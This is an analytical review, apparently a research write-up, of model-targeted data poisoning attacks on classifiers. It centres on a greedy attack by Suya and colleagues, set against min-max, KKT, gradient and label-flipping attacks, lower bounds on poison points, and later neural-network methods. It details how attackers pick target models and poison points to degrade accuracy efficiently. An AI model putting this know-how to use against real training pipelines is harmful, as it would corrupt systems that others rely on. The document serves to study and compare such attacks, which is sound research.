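| Logistic | Gradient attack of Demontis and colleagues | 98.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

At 5% poison, the greedy attack caused 0.8 percentage points more test error than the min-max attack, or about 17 more errors on the 2,163 test images. At 30%, the difference was 8.6 percentage points, or about 186 images. The greedy attack also did more damage with 1,951 poisoning points than the min-max attack did with 3,902.

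Raising the min-max attack's budget from 15% to 30% lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. One likely reason is that the attack maximizes a loss that includes the poison points. Their share of that total grows as more are added, even if the model misclassifies no more real images.

Against the SVM, the gradient attacks needed 30% poison to do about as much damage as the min-max attack did with 5%.

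### Changes to the competing attacks

Suya and colleagues had to modify all four competing attacks. The min-max attack and Koh and Liang's gradient attack are normally restricted to points that would pass a defender's anomaly filter, which makes them less damaging when there is no filter. Suya and colleagues removed that restriction, which should have strengthened both attacks but means the ranking applies only to victims without defences.

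They also clipped the competing attacks' poison points to valid pixel values, turning anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. After clipping, an optimized point may no longer be the attack's best choice among valid images. For the min-max attack, that best choice would have been easy to find exactly, since every pixel in it is 0 or 1. Clipping gives the same image only if the original pixel values lie far enough outside the valid range.

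The Biggio and Demontis attacks need validation data to compute their gradients, but this dataset has only training and test images, so Suya and colleagues split the clean training set. The two attackers trained on 70% of it (about 9,100 images) and computed gradients on the other 30%, while the victim trained on all 13,007 images plus the poison. These attackers therefore prepared poison for a victim with fewer clean images than the real one had. The greedy attacker simulated the victim's exact training set.

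Both attacks were also very slow, so Suya and colleagues repeated each poison point 10 times in the logistic regression attack and 100 times in the SVM attack, which still took three days. At 5% poison, the SVM attack had only six or seven distinct points. The two-point theorem implies that this is enough in principle, but an attacker who adds 100 copies at a time can adjust the attack only once every 100 points. For the logistic regression attack, they compared 10 copies with one at budgets of 5% and 10% and found a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points. They couldn't run the same check for the SVM attack because the version without copies would have taken too long.

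These handicaps probably don't explain why the gradient attacks did so badly against SVMs. Koh and Liang's attack needed neither the split nor the copies, yet it did about as little damage as the attack that had both.

A more important limitation is that Suya and colleagues cite the original min-max attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, not the version that Koh and colleagues improved by adding a target. The comparison is therefore between an attack with a carefully prepared target and one with no target.

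### A better target with the same error rate

The greedy attack's target in this comparison had 15% test error and a low loss on the clean set. Suya and colleagues found it with an improved version of Koh and colleagues' heuristic. In the original heuristic, the attacker trains candidate targets with label-flipped copies of the examples that the clean model fits worst, trying various cutoffs and numbers of copies. The attacker then keeps the candidate with the lowest clean loss among those with the desired error rate. In the improved version, the attacker ranks the examples with a model that they update during the search, instead of always using the clean model.

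The improved targets have nearly the same error rates but are much easier to reach. The table gives the number of poison points the greedy attack needed to come 0.1-close to each SVM target.

| Nominal error | Target's accuracy, original / improved | Total loss on the clean set, original / improved | Poison points, original / improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.0 / 94.9 | 2,254.6 / 1,767.1 | 2,170 / 1,340 |
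| 10% | 88.8 / 88.9 | 4,941.0 / 3,233.1 | 5,810 / 2,432 |
| 15% | 83.3 / 84.5 | 5,428.4 / 4,641.6 | 6,762 / 3,206 |

Suya and colleagues present this as confirmation of their convergence theorem, whose bound is smaller for targets with a lower clean loss. The six targets fit this prediction well in one respect, because their order is the same whether they are ranked by clean loss or by the number of points needed.

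However, clean loss can't be the whole explanation. The original 10% target has only 6% more clean loss than the improved 15% target, but it took 81% more points to reach. All three improved targets needed about 0.7 to 0.8 points per unit of clean loss, while the original ones needed 1.0 to 1.2. The new heuristic must therefore have improved something else. It may have reduced the size of the targets' weights, which affects the bound through the penalty term but isn't reported in the table. Also, the bound is only an upper limit, so the number of points needn't be proportional to the loss.

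Only the counts for the original targets conflict with the main results. Random variation probably didn't cause this, because four runs of the main experiment gave identical counts. The targets also seem to be the same, since their test accuracies match.

One possible explanation is that the researchers added two copies of each poison point per round in this experiment, a variant they tried on the digit images to save time. This would always produce even totals, and all six counts in the table are even. If odd and even totals were equally likely, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. Larger steps could also make the gap take longer to fall below 0.1. This is only a guess, but if it is right, both kinds of target went through the same procedure and the comparison between them still holds.

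### Aiming for more error than needed

An attacker who wants 5% error can choose a target classifier with a higher error. In one version of the preprint, Suya and colleagues report that the greedy attack needed about 1,500 points to produce 5% error with a 5% target, but only about 500 with a 15% target. The 500-point figure looks too low, because in the main comparison with objective-driven attacks, 650 points with a 15% target produced only 3.8% error. A higher-error target may still reduce the number of points needed, because the attacker can stop well before reaching it.

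The convergence theorem doesn't predict this advantage, because it concerns how close the victim's model gets to the target, while this attacker cares about how much damage the model does as it moves there. A target with more errors usually has a higher clean loss, so the model takes longer to get close to it.

A target model's high error rate alone doesn't make the attack effective either. With the original targets, 1,737 poisoning points aimed at 5% error left the SVM with 94.6% accuracy, but about 3,715 points aimed at 15% error left it with 97.3%. In their conference slides, Suya and colleagues therefore recommend targets that combine a stronger objective with a low loss on the clean data.

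Even the improved 15% target may have limited the damage at the largest budget in the comparison. At 30% poison, the SVM's accuracy was 84.3%, slightly below the 84.5% of the improved target in the table above. If the researchers used that target, the attack had already reduced accuracy to the target's level, and a less accurate target might have led to more damage.

### Label flipping on the digit images

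The label flipping that produces the original targets is an attack in its own right, so it gives another baseline for the greedy attack.

| Nominal error | Flipped examples | Greedy attack's points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,510 | 1,737 | 73% |
| 10% | 8,648 | 5,458 | 37% |
| 15% | 10,825 | 6,192 | 43% |

Both columns use the same target, so its quality can't explain why the greedy attack needs fewer poisoning points. But the attacks didn't do equal damage. With the 15% target, label flipping produced 16.7% error and the greedy attack 14.1%. The label-flipping counts also aren't the smallest possible, because the heuristic selects the candidate with the lowest clean loss rather than the one that needs the fewest flipped examples. An attacker who tried to minimize that number could probably have narrowed the gap.

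The KKT attack did at least as much damage as the greedy attack with the same numbers of poison points, so it achieved a similar reduction in the points needed. Both attacks optimize the features of the poison points toward a known model, which seems to be why they need fewer points on SVMs.

### Label flipping against a subpopulation

Flipping labels works much better when the attacker wants to mislead the model about one small group. Suya and colleagues used the Adult census data to test an attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The attacker randomly picks training examples from the targeted group, flips their labels and adds them to the training set. This requires no target model or optimization.

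The greedy attack ran first, until the classifier's test accuracy on the targeted group fell to 0%. The label-flipping attack then got the same number of poisoning points. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on that group after the label-flipping attack.

| Victim | Targeted group | Poison points | Accuracy after label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Cluster 0 | 1,252 | 31.4% |
| SVM | Cluster 1 | 1,268 | 2.8% |
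| SVM | Cluster 2 | 1,179 | 15.5% |
| Logistic | Cluster 0 | 1,575 | 15.9% |
| Logistic | Cluster 1 | 1,336 | 14.0% |
| Logistic | Cluster 2 | 1,649 | 19.1% |

The greedy attack did more damage in all six cases, but label flipping usually did most of that damage too. The comparison also stops when the greedy attack succeeds, so it doesn't show how many more flipped examples label flipping would have needed to do the same damage. For Cluster 1 with the SVM, it might have needed only a few.

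Suya and colleagues give two reasons why such a simple attack does well here. The first is that members of a small group are similar, so flipped examples from the group mostly affect the model's predictions for that group. They report that label flipping became less effective as they enlarged the group, and much less effective when the group was the whole population. The number of flipped examples may also have contributed. The 20 clusters contain an average of 784 training examples each, so more than 1,100 flipped examples would outnumber the clean ones in an average cluster.

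Their second reason is that the Adult data have mostly binary features, which leave little to optimize. If so, the greedy attack should have a larger advantage on data with continuous features, but these experiments don't include a small group with such features.

The choice of target mattered in this comparison too. Suya and colleagues wanted 100% error on the group and couldn't aim any higher, so they chose targets with a larger loss on the group's training examples and a relatively low loss on the whole clean set. Such a target puts the group further on the wrong side of the boundary, so the victim's model can misclassify every member before it gets close to the target. The researchers found that these targets worked better than the original ones. The SVM attacks used 1,179 to 1,268 points, down from 1,866 to 2,163 in the main experiments, although part of that reduction comes from stopping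 at 0% accuracy instead of at a small loss gap.

### Is it the selection rule or the target?

For SVMs on the digit images, the greedy attack with its original, less ambitious 15% target would have done less damage than the min-max attack at all three budgets in the comparison, though the results would have been close. The greedy attack left 97.8% accuracy after about 1,238 points, while the min-max attack left 97.0% after only 650. With 1,737 points, the greedy attack left 94.6% accuracy, and the min-max attack left 93.9% with 1,951. The greedy attack needed about 4,954 points to bring accuracy down to 92.7%, while the min-max attack had reached 92.9% with 3,902.

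A real attacker can prepare a good target, so the greedy attack's lead is a valid result for preparing the target and selecting the poisoning points together. In the published paper, Suya and colleagues claim an advantage over objective-driven attacks only with "carefully selected target models". But the lead over the min-max attack can't be credited to the selection rule alone.

The greedy rule contributed more to the results on logistic regression. Even with the original targets, the greedy attack left 95.2% accuracy with 756 points, 90.4% with 2,113 and 87.1% with 3,907. The gradient attack left 98.2%, 97.6% and 95.7% with roughly the same numbers of points. The target alone wasn't enough, because the KKT attack had the same 15% target and left 97.1% accuracy with 3,907 points. The greedy rule helped by making the attacker's search easier, but how much it helped is less certain because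 the gradient attack had to use a split training set and repeated points.

To separate the two effects for SVMs, researchers would have to give the improved target to the KKT attack and to the min-max attack that uses a target. The preprint compares the greedy and KKT attacks from start to finish, and the greedy attack reaches the desired error rates with far fewer points. But in that test the greedy attack used the improved targets while the KKT attack used the original ones.

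## How efficient is the attack in poison points and in computation?

The greedy attack uses poison points efficiently, at least on the Adult data, but the attacker has to retrain the model after choosing each point. The attacker does this computation privately beforehand. Getting each point into the victim's training set takes further effort and perhaps risks discovery.

### The fewest points that could work

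Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of poison points needed to produce a target model exactly. The bound applies to every attack that only adds points.

The argument compares the target θ_p with any other model θ. Let l_0 be the total loss on the clean set plus N copies of the penalty, as in the convergence proof. Before the attack, the target's deficit against θ is

A(θ) = l_0(θ_p) − l_0(θ).

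One poison point can reduce this deficit by at most

B(θ) = max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)] + C_R · [R(θ) − R(θ_p)],

where the maximum runs over all allowed points. If n points make the victim learn θ_p, the target can't have a higher training loss than θ on the combined data. The n points must therefore remove the whole deficit, which requires n · B(θ) ≥ A(θ), or

n ≥ A(θ)/B(θ).

With fewer poison points than the bound, θ has a lower training loss than the target, so the victim won't learn the target. Every choice of θ gives a valid bound, and the largest is the best. The proof doesn't use convexity and only assumes that the victim finds the model with the lowest training loss.

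The convergence theorem and the lower bound both use the clean model's deficit, but the convergence theorem divides it by the small gap the attacker wants to reach, while the lower bound divides it by roughly the large gap at the start. The two can give very different numbers for the same target.

An earlier lower bound by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) applies only to victims who train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and usually makes the model less accurate.

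### Bounds from the attack's own models

The attacker can compute a bound from each model trained during the attack. The search for the next poison point already gives the maximum loss gap, so the only extra work is measuring the model's loss on the clean set.

In the one-weight example with a target of −0.5, the clean model's deficit is 14.625 and each poison point can remove at most 1.5375 of it, so reaching the target takes at least 9.51 points. The later models give a tighter lower bound.

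| Poison points added | Current model | Lower bound from this model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 1 | 9.51 |
| 9 | 0.526 | 9.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.51 |
| 11 | −0.476 | 11.03 |
| 12 | −0.909 | none (the target has the lower clean loss) |
| 13 | −0.435 | 10.98 |

Poison points come in whole numbers, so a lower bound of 11.03 means the attack needs at least twelve. Twelve copies of z = −0.925 produce the target model exactly, so the lower bound can't be raised above twelve in this case.

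The greedy attack came within 0.024 of the target with eleven points. Any attack needs more than eleven points to match the target exactly and at least eleven to get within 0.05, so the greedy attack used the minimum for the 0.05 goal.

A bound on exact matches therefore can't be used to judge an attack that stops when it is close to the target. Suya and colleagues also derive a version for ε-close models, but it must allow for the largest penalty that any trained model could have. For an SVM, that allowance subtracts one unit of loss per clean example from the deficit. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.05, the bound is only 1.8 points. On MNIST 1–7, the original 15% target has a total clean loss of about 5,428 over 13,007 images, so the bound would be negative. Suya and colleagues note that tighter limits on the penalty would improve the bound.

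In their experiments, Suya and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the model that the greedy attack produced as a new target. The attack's points produce that model exactly, so the exact bound applies. They then run the greedy attack again toward the new target and keep the highest bound from all the models along the way. The bound takes little computation, but the second run takes about as much as the original attack.

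### Points used compared with the bound

The table gives the results for SVMs. The ratio is the number of points used divided by the lower bound.

| Data and original target | Points used | Lower bound | Ratio | Points as share of clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 1.12 | 11.9% |
| Adult, Cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 1.15 | 13.4% |
| Adult, Cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 1.16 | 13.8% |
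| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 1.99 | 13.4% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 1.42 | 42.0% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 1.26 | 47.6% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 1.8% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 45 | 1.98 | 4.9% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 2.04 | 9.4% |

On Adult, the attack used at most 16% more poison points than necessary for the models it produced. Suya and colleagues call this nearly optimal. On Dogfish and for the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, it may have used about twice as many as necessary.

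An attack can be close to the bound and still need a lot of poison. The 6,192 points on MNIST 1–7 make up almost a third of the combined training set. To produce any of the Adult or MNIST models, an attack would need poison equal to at least 6.7% of the clean set, more than twice the 3% limit that Koh and colleagues used.

Choosing a different target model might allow the attack to cause the same damage with fewer poison points. For the 15% target on MNIST 1–7, choosing better points could reduce the number needed by at most 21% if the final model stays the same. Switching to the improved target, which has a similar error rate, reduced the number by 53%.

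### A wasteful attack or a loose bound?

A large ratio can mean that the attack wasted points, that the bound is too low, or both.

The greedy attack can waste points, as it did when it overshot in the one-weight example. Greedy selection also doesn't always find the best points in a related problem, where an attacker adds numerical keys to a sorted list to increase the error of a regression line that predicts each key's position. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) includes an example in which adding the best single key and then the best second key doesn't give the best pair. Checking every combination isn't practical, because the keys typically span a range of at least 1,000 and sometimes more than a billion.

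Suya and colleagues suspect that the attack is the main problem on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. They plotted the bound at every step and found that it peaked in the middle of the run, so running the attack longer didn't improve it. They take this as a sign that the bound may already be tight. But the peak only shows that later models from this run gave worse bounds, and models that the attack never produced could give better ones.

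Such models are easy to find when the loss is convex. Moving a model in a straight line toward the target never lowers its bound, provided the bound is positive and the target is attainable. This is because the deficit A is concave in θ, B is convex, and both are zero at the target, so a model halfway to the target keeps at least half of A and at most half of B. In the one-weight example, the bound is 9.51 for the clean model, 10.25 for a model halfway to the target, and almost 11.05 for models very close to the target.

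The best bound over all models is exact if the attacker can add fractions of a point, the loss is convex and continuous, and the allowed points form a closed, bounded set. A total poison weight of c satisfies every bound when no model θ makes l_0(θ) + c · B(θ) smaller than l_0(θ_p). This expression is convex in θ, so by a minimax theorem we can swap the minimum over models with the maximum over mixtures of poison points. It follows that some mixture of weight c makes the victim learn the target. In the one-weight example, the smallest such weight is 10.5/0.95, or about 11.05.

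The theorem itself is therefore tight apart from rounding. If the reported bounds are too low, that is because Suya and colleagues evaluated them only at models from the attack.

For an SVM on pixel data, the smallest weight is the solution of a linear program. The unknowns for each class are the number of poison images and the sum of their values at each pixel. The gradient cancellation requirement, the pixel limits and the limit on the target's loss are all linear in these unknowns. With 784 pixels, there are 1,570 unknowns, plus one for each clean image exactly at the corner of the hinge loss. A standard solver could handle a problem of this size, and the solution would show how many of the 1,737 points used for the 5% target were unnecessary.

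Suya and colleagues also computed bounds for the models that the KKT attack produced on MNIST 1–7 with the same numbers of points. The bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, which give ratios of 2.03, 1.34 and 1.23. They conclude that the KKT attack isn't very efficient either. But these ratios are close to those of the greedy attack, which we would also expect if the procedure for computing the bounds underestimated the minimum number of points for both attacks.

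The paper reports no bounds for logistic regression, because a gradient search may miss the largest loss gap, which would make B too small and the bound too high. The logistic loss never changes faster than the weighted sum θᵀx, so the loss gap between two models is at most the largest difference between their weighted sums. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can compute this difference exactly and use it in place of the gap to get a weaker but valid bound.

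### What happens when features have no limit?

The bound is zero for any comparison model whose loss gap has no upper limit, because B is then infinite. In the one-weight example, the clean model's gap has no upper limit if x can take any value, because the clean model's loss keeps growing as z falls, while the target's loss stays at zero once z is below −2.

In the published version, Suya and colleagues argue that a bound of zero is still informative, because an attacker with such freedom may need only a few points, possibly just one. This is true if the attacker only wants to cause damage. A single point at z = −11 moves the trained weight from 1 to about −0.09, so the model misclassifies all ten clean examples.

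Reaching the target of −0.5 is harder, even with unlimited features. The all-zero model has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so its loss gap can't exceed 1 whatever the features are. Comparing the target with this model gives a bound of 5.19, so an infinite gap for another comparison model doesn't make the best bound zero. Six copies of z = −1.8 produce the target exactly, so removing the limit on x cuts the minimum from twelve points to six.

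### What each step costs

The greedy attacker avoids the bilevel problem, so it does not need to differentiate through training as gradient attacks do. Each poison point takes only one ordinary training run and one search, and the attacker can use the victim's training software unmodified.

However, the attacker may have to repeat these steps thousands of times. The largest attack on MNIST 1–7 took 6,192 training runs, on datasets that grew from 13,007 to more than 19,000 images. Even if each run passed over the data only once, the attacker would process about 100 million images. The searches would also require solving roughly 25,000 linear programs, at two per label in each round. The smallest attack on Dogfish needed only 32 rounds.

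In the published version, Suya and colleagues say that a typical laptop can run all their experiments. They didn't focus on computational cost, because an attacker can generate the poison offline.

Retraining should also take less computation than training from scratch, because the attacker can start from the previous model. Adding one point to thousands barely changes the solution of a strongly convex problem. With C_R = 0.01, the convergence argument implies that one new image can move the MNIST 1–7 model's parameter vector by at most about 0.2, while the vector's length can reach about 14.

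Another way to save time is to add several copies of each point before retraining. On MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues found that adding two copies cut the running time roughly in half and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7% for the same number of points. Retraining after every point is therefore unnecessary, at least when the clean set is large. In the one-weight example, with only ten clean examples, adding two copies at a time would move the weight from 0 after ten poison points to −0.909 after twelve, skipping the best model.

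If the three-day run of Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack covered the full 30% budget, it produced about 39 distinct points and took nearly two hours for each. Without a running time for the greedy attack on the same task, we can't tell how much faster it is. The KKT attack needs no training during its search, so it may well be faster than the greedy attack for a single target and budget.

Other attacks generate many points at once. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) parameterizes the attacker, so each parameter update changes all the poison points together. The method can produce tens of thousands of coordinated points, but it uses second-order information, which the greedy attack avoids.

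### The cost of finding a target

The attacker also needs computation to choose a target. The heuristic of Koh and colleagues trains one candidate model for each combination of settings, which is little work compared with thousands of training runs. Most of the work is in finding out which candidate leads to the most damage.

The greedy attack takes 6,192 training runs per target, so testing 48 targets, as many as Koh and colleagues tried on the Enron data, would take about 300,000. The lower bound could reduce this work, because computing it at the clean model takes only one search per target. An attacker could discard every target whose lower bound for an exact match exceeds the budget, though moving the model only partway toward some of those targets might do enough damage.

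### Do exact methods give a better yardstick?

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes the worst possible poisoning attack exactly for some small models. It puts the changes to the data, every training step and the final test into a single optimization problem. Some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, such as the one that records whether the attacker changes a particular example. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack allowed and a proof that no other does more damage. If it runs out of time, it still gives a valid upper limit on the damage.

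This approach works only on very small problems so far. The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and a time limit of one hour. On Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove its attack was optimal only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels.

The results also don't transfer directly to the greedy attack. The attacker in this work changes or replaces existing examples, while the greedy attacker adds new ones. The victim takes a fixed number of gradient steps from known weights, with the examples in a known order. It took only 16 steps on Iris, a flower dataset with 80 training examples. The guarantee covers that one training run, whereas Suya and colleagues assume the victim trains to the minimum.

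A fair test would require a version of Sosnin and colleagues' solver that handles added points, and a victim who trains to the minimum loss. They note that the solver can start from an existing attack's solution, so researchers could give it the greedy attack's points and see how much it improves on them. This would measure how efficiently the attack does damage, including the choice of target, which the 2021 bound doesn't cover.

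Approximate certificates scale better. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin et al. calculate a region containing every parameter vector that training could reach under a given amount of poisoning. A target outside this region would need more poison. But the region may contain many models that no attack can reach, so this method could greatly underestimate the minimum poison needed. In the 2026 experiments, existing approximate methods could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in any setting.

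In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must flip before a linear classifier can fit all the resulting labels and also give one test point the desired class. They prove that deciding whether a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. An exact solver works only for small datasets, so for larger ones they split the training data into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound on the number of flips needed, because a classifier that fits the flipped labels must disagree with at least the minimum number of original labels in every part.

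They also compute an upper bound on the number of flips needed by constructing a set of flips that works. In one handwritten digit dataset with thousands of examples, flipping two labels was enough to change a prediction from "0" to "4". These numbers can't be compared with those of the greedy attack, because flipping a label removes an honest example as well as adding a false one, and the label-flipping attacker wants to change only one prediction.

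The problem Gupta and colleagues study is hard partly because many classifiers give the test point the desired class, and each may require a different set of flips. When the target model is fixed, the attacker only has to find the poison points, so the linear program described above is enough for an SVM on pixel data.

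## Does the method work on neural networks, with less knowledge or against defences?

The convergence theorem covers convex models whose training the attacker can simulate exactly. Suya and colleagues tried the greedy attack on small neural networks, where it worked only after they restricted the search and removed most of the randomness from training. They tested no defences. Later researchers have used target models to attack larger networks, but with other methods.

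### Where the proof needs convexity

The proof assumes that retraining finds the model with the lowest total loss. Gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a model with a higher loss, and the target may then have a lower training loss than the victim's model. This makes the target's deficit negative, and the argument that bounds the total reduction no longer holds.

The proof would not carry over to neural networks even if training always found the global minimum of the loss. Under strong convexity, one added point can move the model only slightly, which limits how much of the deficit retraining adds back. A network's loss can have several distant minima with nearly equal values, so one point can change which of them is the global minimum and move the model far away. Retraining can then add back almost as much of the deficit as the point removed, round after round, and regret may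 grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The definition of an attainable model also excludes almost every network. Swapping two different units in one hidden layer, along with all their weights, gives a different parameter vector with the same predictions and penalty, so neither vector can be the unique minimizer on any dataset. The attacker could settle for a network that behaves like the target, but training on a single dataset can also produce networks that behave differently.

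The greedy choice doesn't depend on convexity, but finding the point with the largest loss gap is harder because the gap between two networks can have very many local maxima.

### A three-layer network on two digits

The victim in the 2021 experiments was a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a non-linear function. It had three layers and learned to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. The attacker wanted it to classify images of 1 as 7. Suya and colleagues again compared their attack with random label flipping.

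Neither attack worked reliably at first. Four runs of label flipping with the same starting weights, batch size and amount of poison gave very different error rates, because each run processed the data in a different random order. Changing only the starting weights also changed the results a lot. The researchers therefore trained on the whole dataset at every step and used the same starting weights for the target model and every current model. They made the target model by label flipping.

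The greedy attack still failed. The maximum loss gap dropped sharply within a few rounds, but accuracy on the targeted class fell by less than 2%, even when the poison set was 55% of the size of the clean set. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect a mismatch between the attacker's aim and the loss function.

A search that missed the largest gaps would also explain the failure. The network's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. If the target gives an image of a 1 a 90% probability of being a 7, its loss on that image with the wrong label 7 is about 0.11. If the current model still classifies the image as a 1, it gives the label 7 a probability below 50%, so its loss is above 0.69 and the loss gap is more than 0.58. So if the target confidently misclassified many images that the current model got right, the true maximum gap was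 still large, even if the search missed it.

The change that made the attack work fits this explanation. The researchers split the data into two equal halves, trained the victim on one and let the attacker choose only mislabelled images from the other. The attacker could then check every candidate and find the largest gap among them exactly. With a perfect search, a smaller choice of points can never offer a larger gap, so the improvement suggests that the original search was overlooking good points. (The appendix describes the candidates as images of 7 labelled 1, which is the reverse of the stated aim. One of the two descriptions is presumably a slip.)

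With the restricted search, the loss gap and the distance between the parameters both fell smoothly to zero, and the greedy attack did much more damage than label flipping. Adding ten copies of each point per round gave similar results and cut the running time by nearly 90%. The conditions favoured the attack because the attacker knew the victim's starting weights and had made the target model from the same weights.

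In a more realistic test, the attacker didn't know the starting weights. The greedy attack still beat label flipping, but it was less effective and its success varied widely across ten sets of starting weights. Some of these already made the model prone to errors on the targeted class, so the attacker needed less poison. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the accuracy curves were erratic even though the loss gap fell smoothly.

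A linear SVM already classifies 98.9% of these test images correctly, so the experiments say little about networks trained for harder tasks.

### Which targets can poison reach?

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu and colleagues ask which targets an attacker can reach with a given amount of poison. They call a target "poisoning reachable" if some set of poison points makes the gradient of the training loss zero at the target. Such a target minimizes the loss if the model is convex, but in a neural network it could also be a saddle point, or a minimum that the victim's training never finds, so the victim may not learn it.

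For logistic regression without a penalty, the condition gives a simple minimum amount of poison. Let g_c be the average loss gradient on the clean examples at θ_p, and g_p the average on the n poison points. The target is reachable if

g_c + (n/N) · g_p = 0.

As in the earlier limit on the length of attainable models, the inner product of θ_p with the gradient of any example is at least about −0.28. Taking the inner product of the equation with θ_p therefore gives

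n/N ≥ θ_pᵀg_c / 0.28.

An attacker can compute this threshold from the target and the clean data, without training anything or searching for poison points. If feature values are unbounded and θ_pᵀg_c isn't zero, any amount of poison above the threshold is also enough. Least-squares regression has no threshold, because a few sufficiently extreme points can produce any target.

The threshold depends on the size of the target's weights as well as its predictions. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three clean data points, two with positive labels at x = −1 and x = 1 and one with a negative label at x = 0. The clean model has a feature weight of 0 and a bias of log 2, so it predicts a positive label everywhere. Doubling the bias doesn't change any prediction, but producing the doubled model takes poison equal to 67% of the clean data.

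The effect also appears on MNIST, the full set of ten handwritten digits. Halving the parameters of a logistic regression target reduced its threshold from 115% of the clean set to 54%. With 3% poison, the attack then lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points instead of 23. Suya and colleagues' heuristic searches for targets with a low loss on the clean data, which may favour smaller weights when a target makes many confident mistakes.

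For neural networks, Lu and colleagues apply the argument only to the last layer. Reaching the threshold is then necessary but may not be sufficient, because the gradients of the other layers must cancel too. The proven threshold falls as the number of classes grows, and with ten classes it is about a quarter of the two-class value. The researchers still use the two-class formula in their experiments because they find it more informative, so an attack could reach a ten-class target with less poison than the reported threshold without contradicting the theory.

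### Gradient Canceling on larger networks

Lu and colleagues then test Gradient Canceling, which needs no retraining during the search, like the KKT attack. They make the target models with an existing method that raises a trained model's error by changing its parameters directly, within a limit on the size of the change.

The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the victims lost. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 200 classes. ResNets are deep convolutional networks. TGDA is the attack from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Gradient matching searches for poison whose gradient points in a direction that raises the error.

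| Victim | Target's loss of accuracy | Gradient Canceling, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 100% poison | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
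| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Gradient Canceling did more damage than the other two attacks on every victim, and it did a lot of damage even without reaching its targets. On CIFAR-10, the reported threshold for reaching the target was 129% of the clean set, but 3% poison caused almost two thirds of the accuracy loss that reaching the target would have caused. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much poison an attacker needs to do harm.

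These results seem to depend partly on poison images with pixel values outside the normal range. When the researchers clipped the finished MNIST poison images to the range of the clean data, the damage at 3% poison fell from 22.8 to 11.3 percentage points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. The 2021 experiments on digit images allowed only valid pixel values, so their results aren't comparable with the unclipped figures.

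The victims also started from the same random seed under every attack. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but it doesn't show how much the damage varies with the starting weights, which was the main difficulty in the 2021 experiments.

Lu and colleagues didn't run the greedy attack. They say it takes a lot of computation and that its lower bound on the number of poison points may be hard to compute even for logistic regression. The computation would be a serious obstacle on large networks. With 3% poison on CIFAR-10, an attacker who added one image at a time would have to train more than a thousand ResNets.

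### Victims with constraints

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on intelligent transportation systems (ITS) whose models must satisfy constraints. For example, a model that predicts the queue at a traffic light may have to respect the minimum and maximum length of the green phase.

Their attacker changes existing training data in small steps, each meant to bring the trained model closer to the target. With constraints, the slope of the trained model's response to the data can change suddenly, so an ordinary gradient may not exist. The researchers instead use a semi-derivative, which measures the rate of change in one chosen direction. For example, the function x + 2|x| has no gradient at x = 0, but it rises at a rate of 3 to the right and 1 to the left. An attacker who wants to increase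 it can still tell that moving right is better.

They derive conditions under which the method converges to any attainable target and illustrate it in a simulation with an SVM that detects lane changes. Their attacker also has full knowledge of the data and the model.

The 2021 greedy attack can handle some constraints on learning, although Wang and colleagues describe earlier model-targeted attacks, including this one, as limited to learning without constraints. The attack doesn't use the gradient of the trained model with respect to the data. If the constraints restrict the parameters to a fixed convex set, a strongly convex objective still has a unique minimum there, and the regret argument gives the same kind of bound, provided the target is attainable under the same constraints. The 2021 proof doesn't cover constraints that depend on the training data, which Wang and colleagues also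 allow.

### Using target models to measure difficulty

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use target parameters to estimate how hard an attack would be without running it. The attacks they study make a network misclassify one particular test image as a chosen class. The attacker replaces a small part of the training set with slightly altered images that keep their correct labels.

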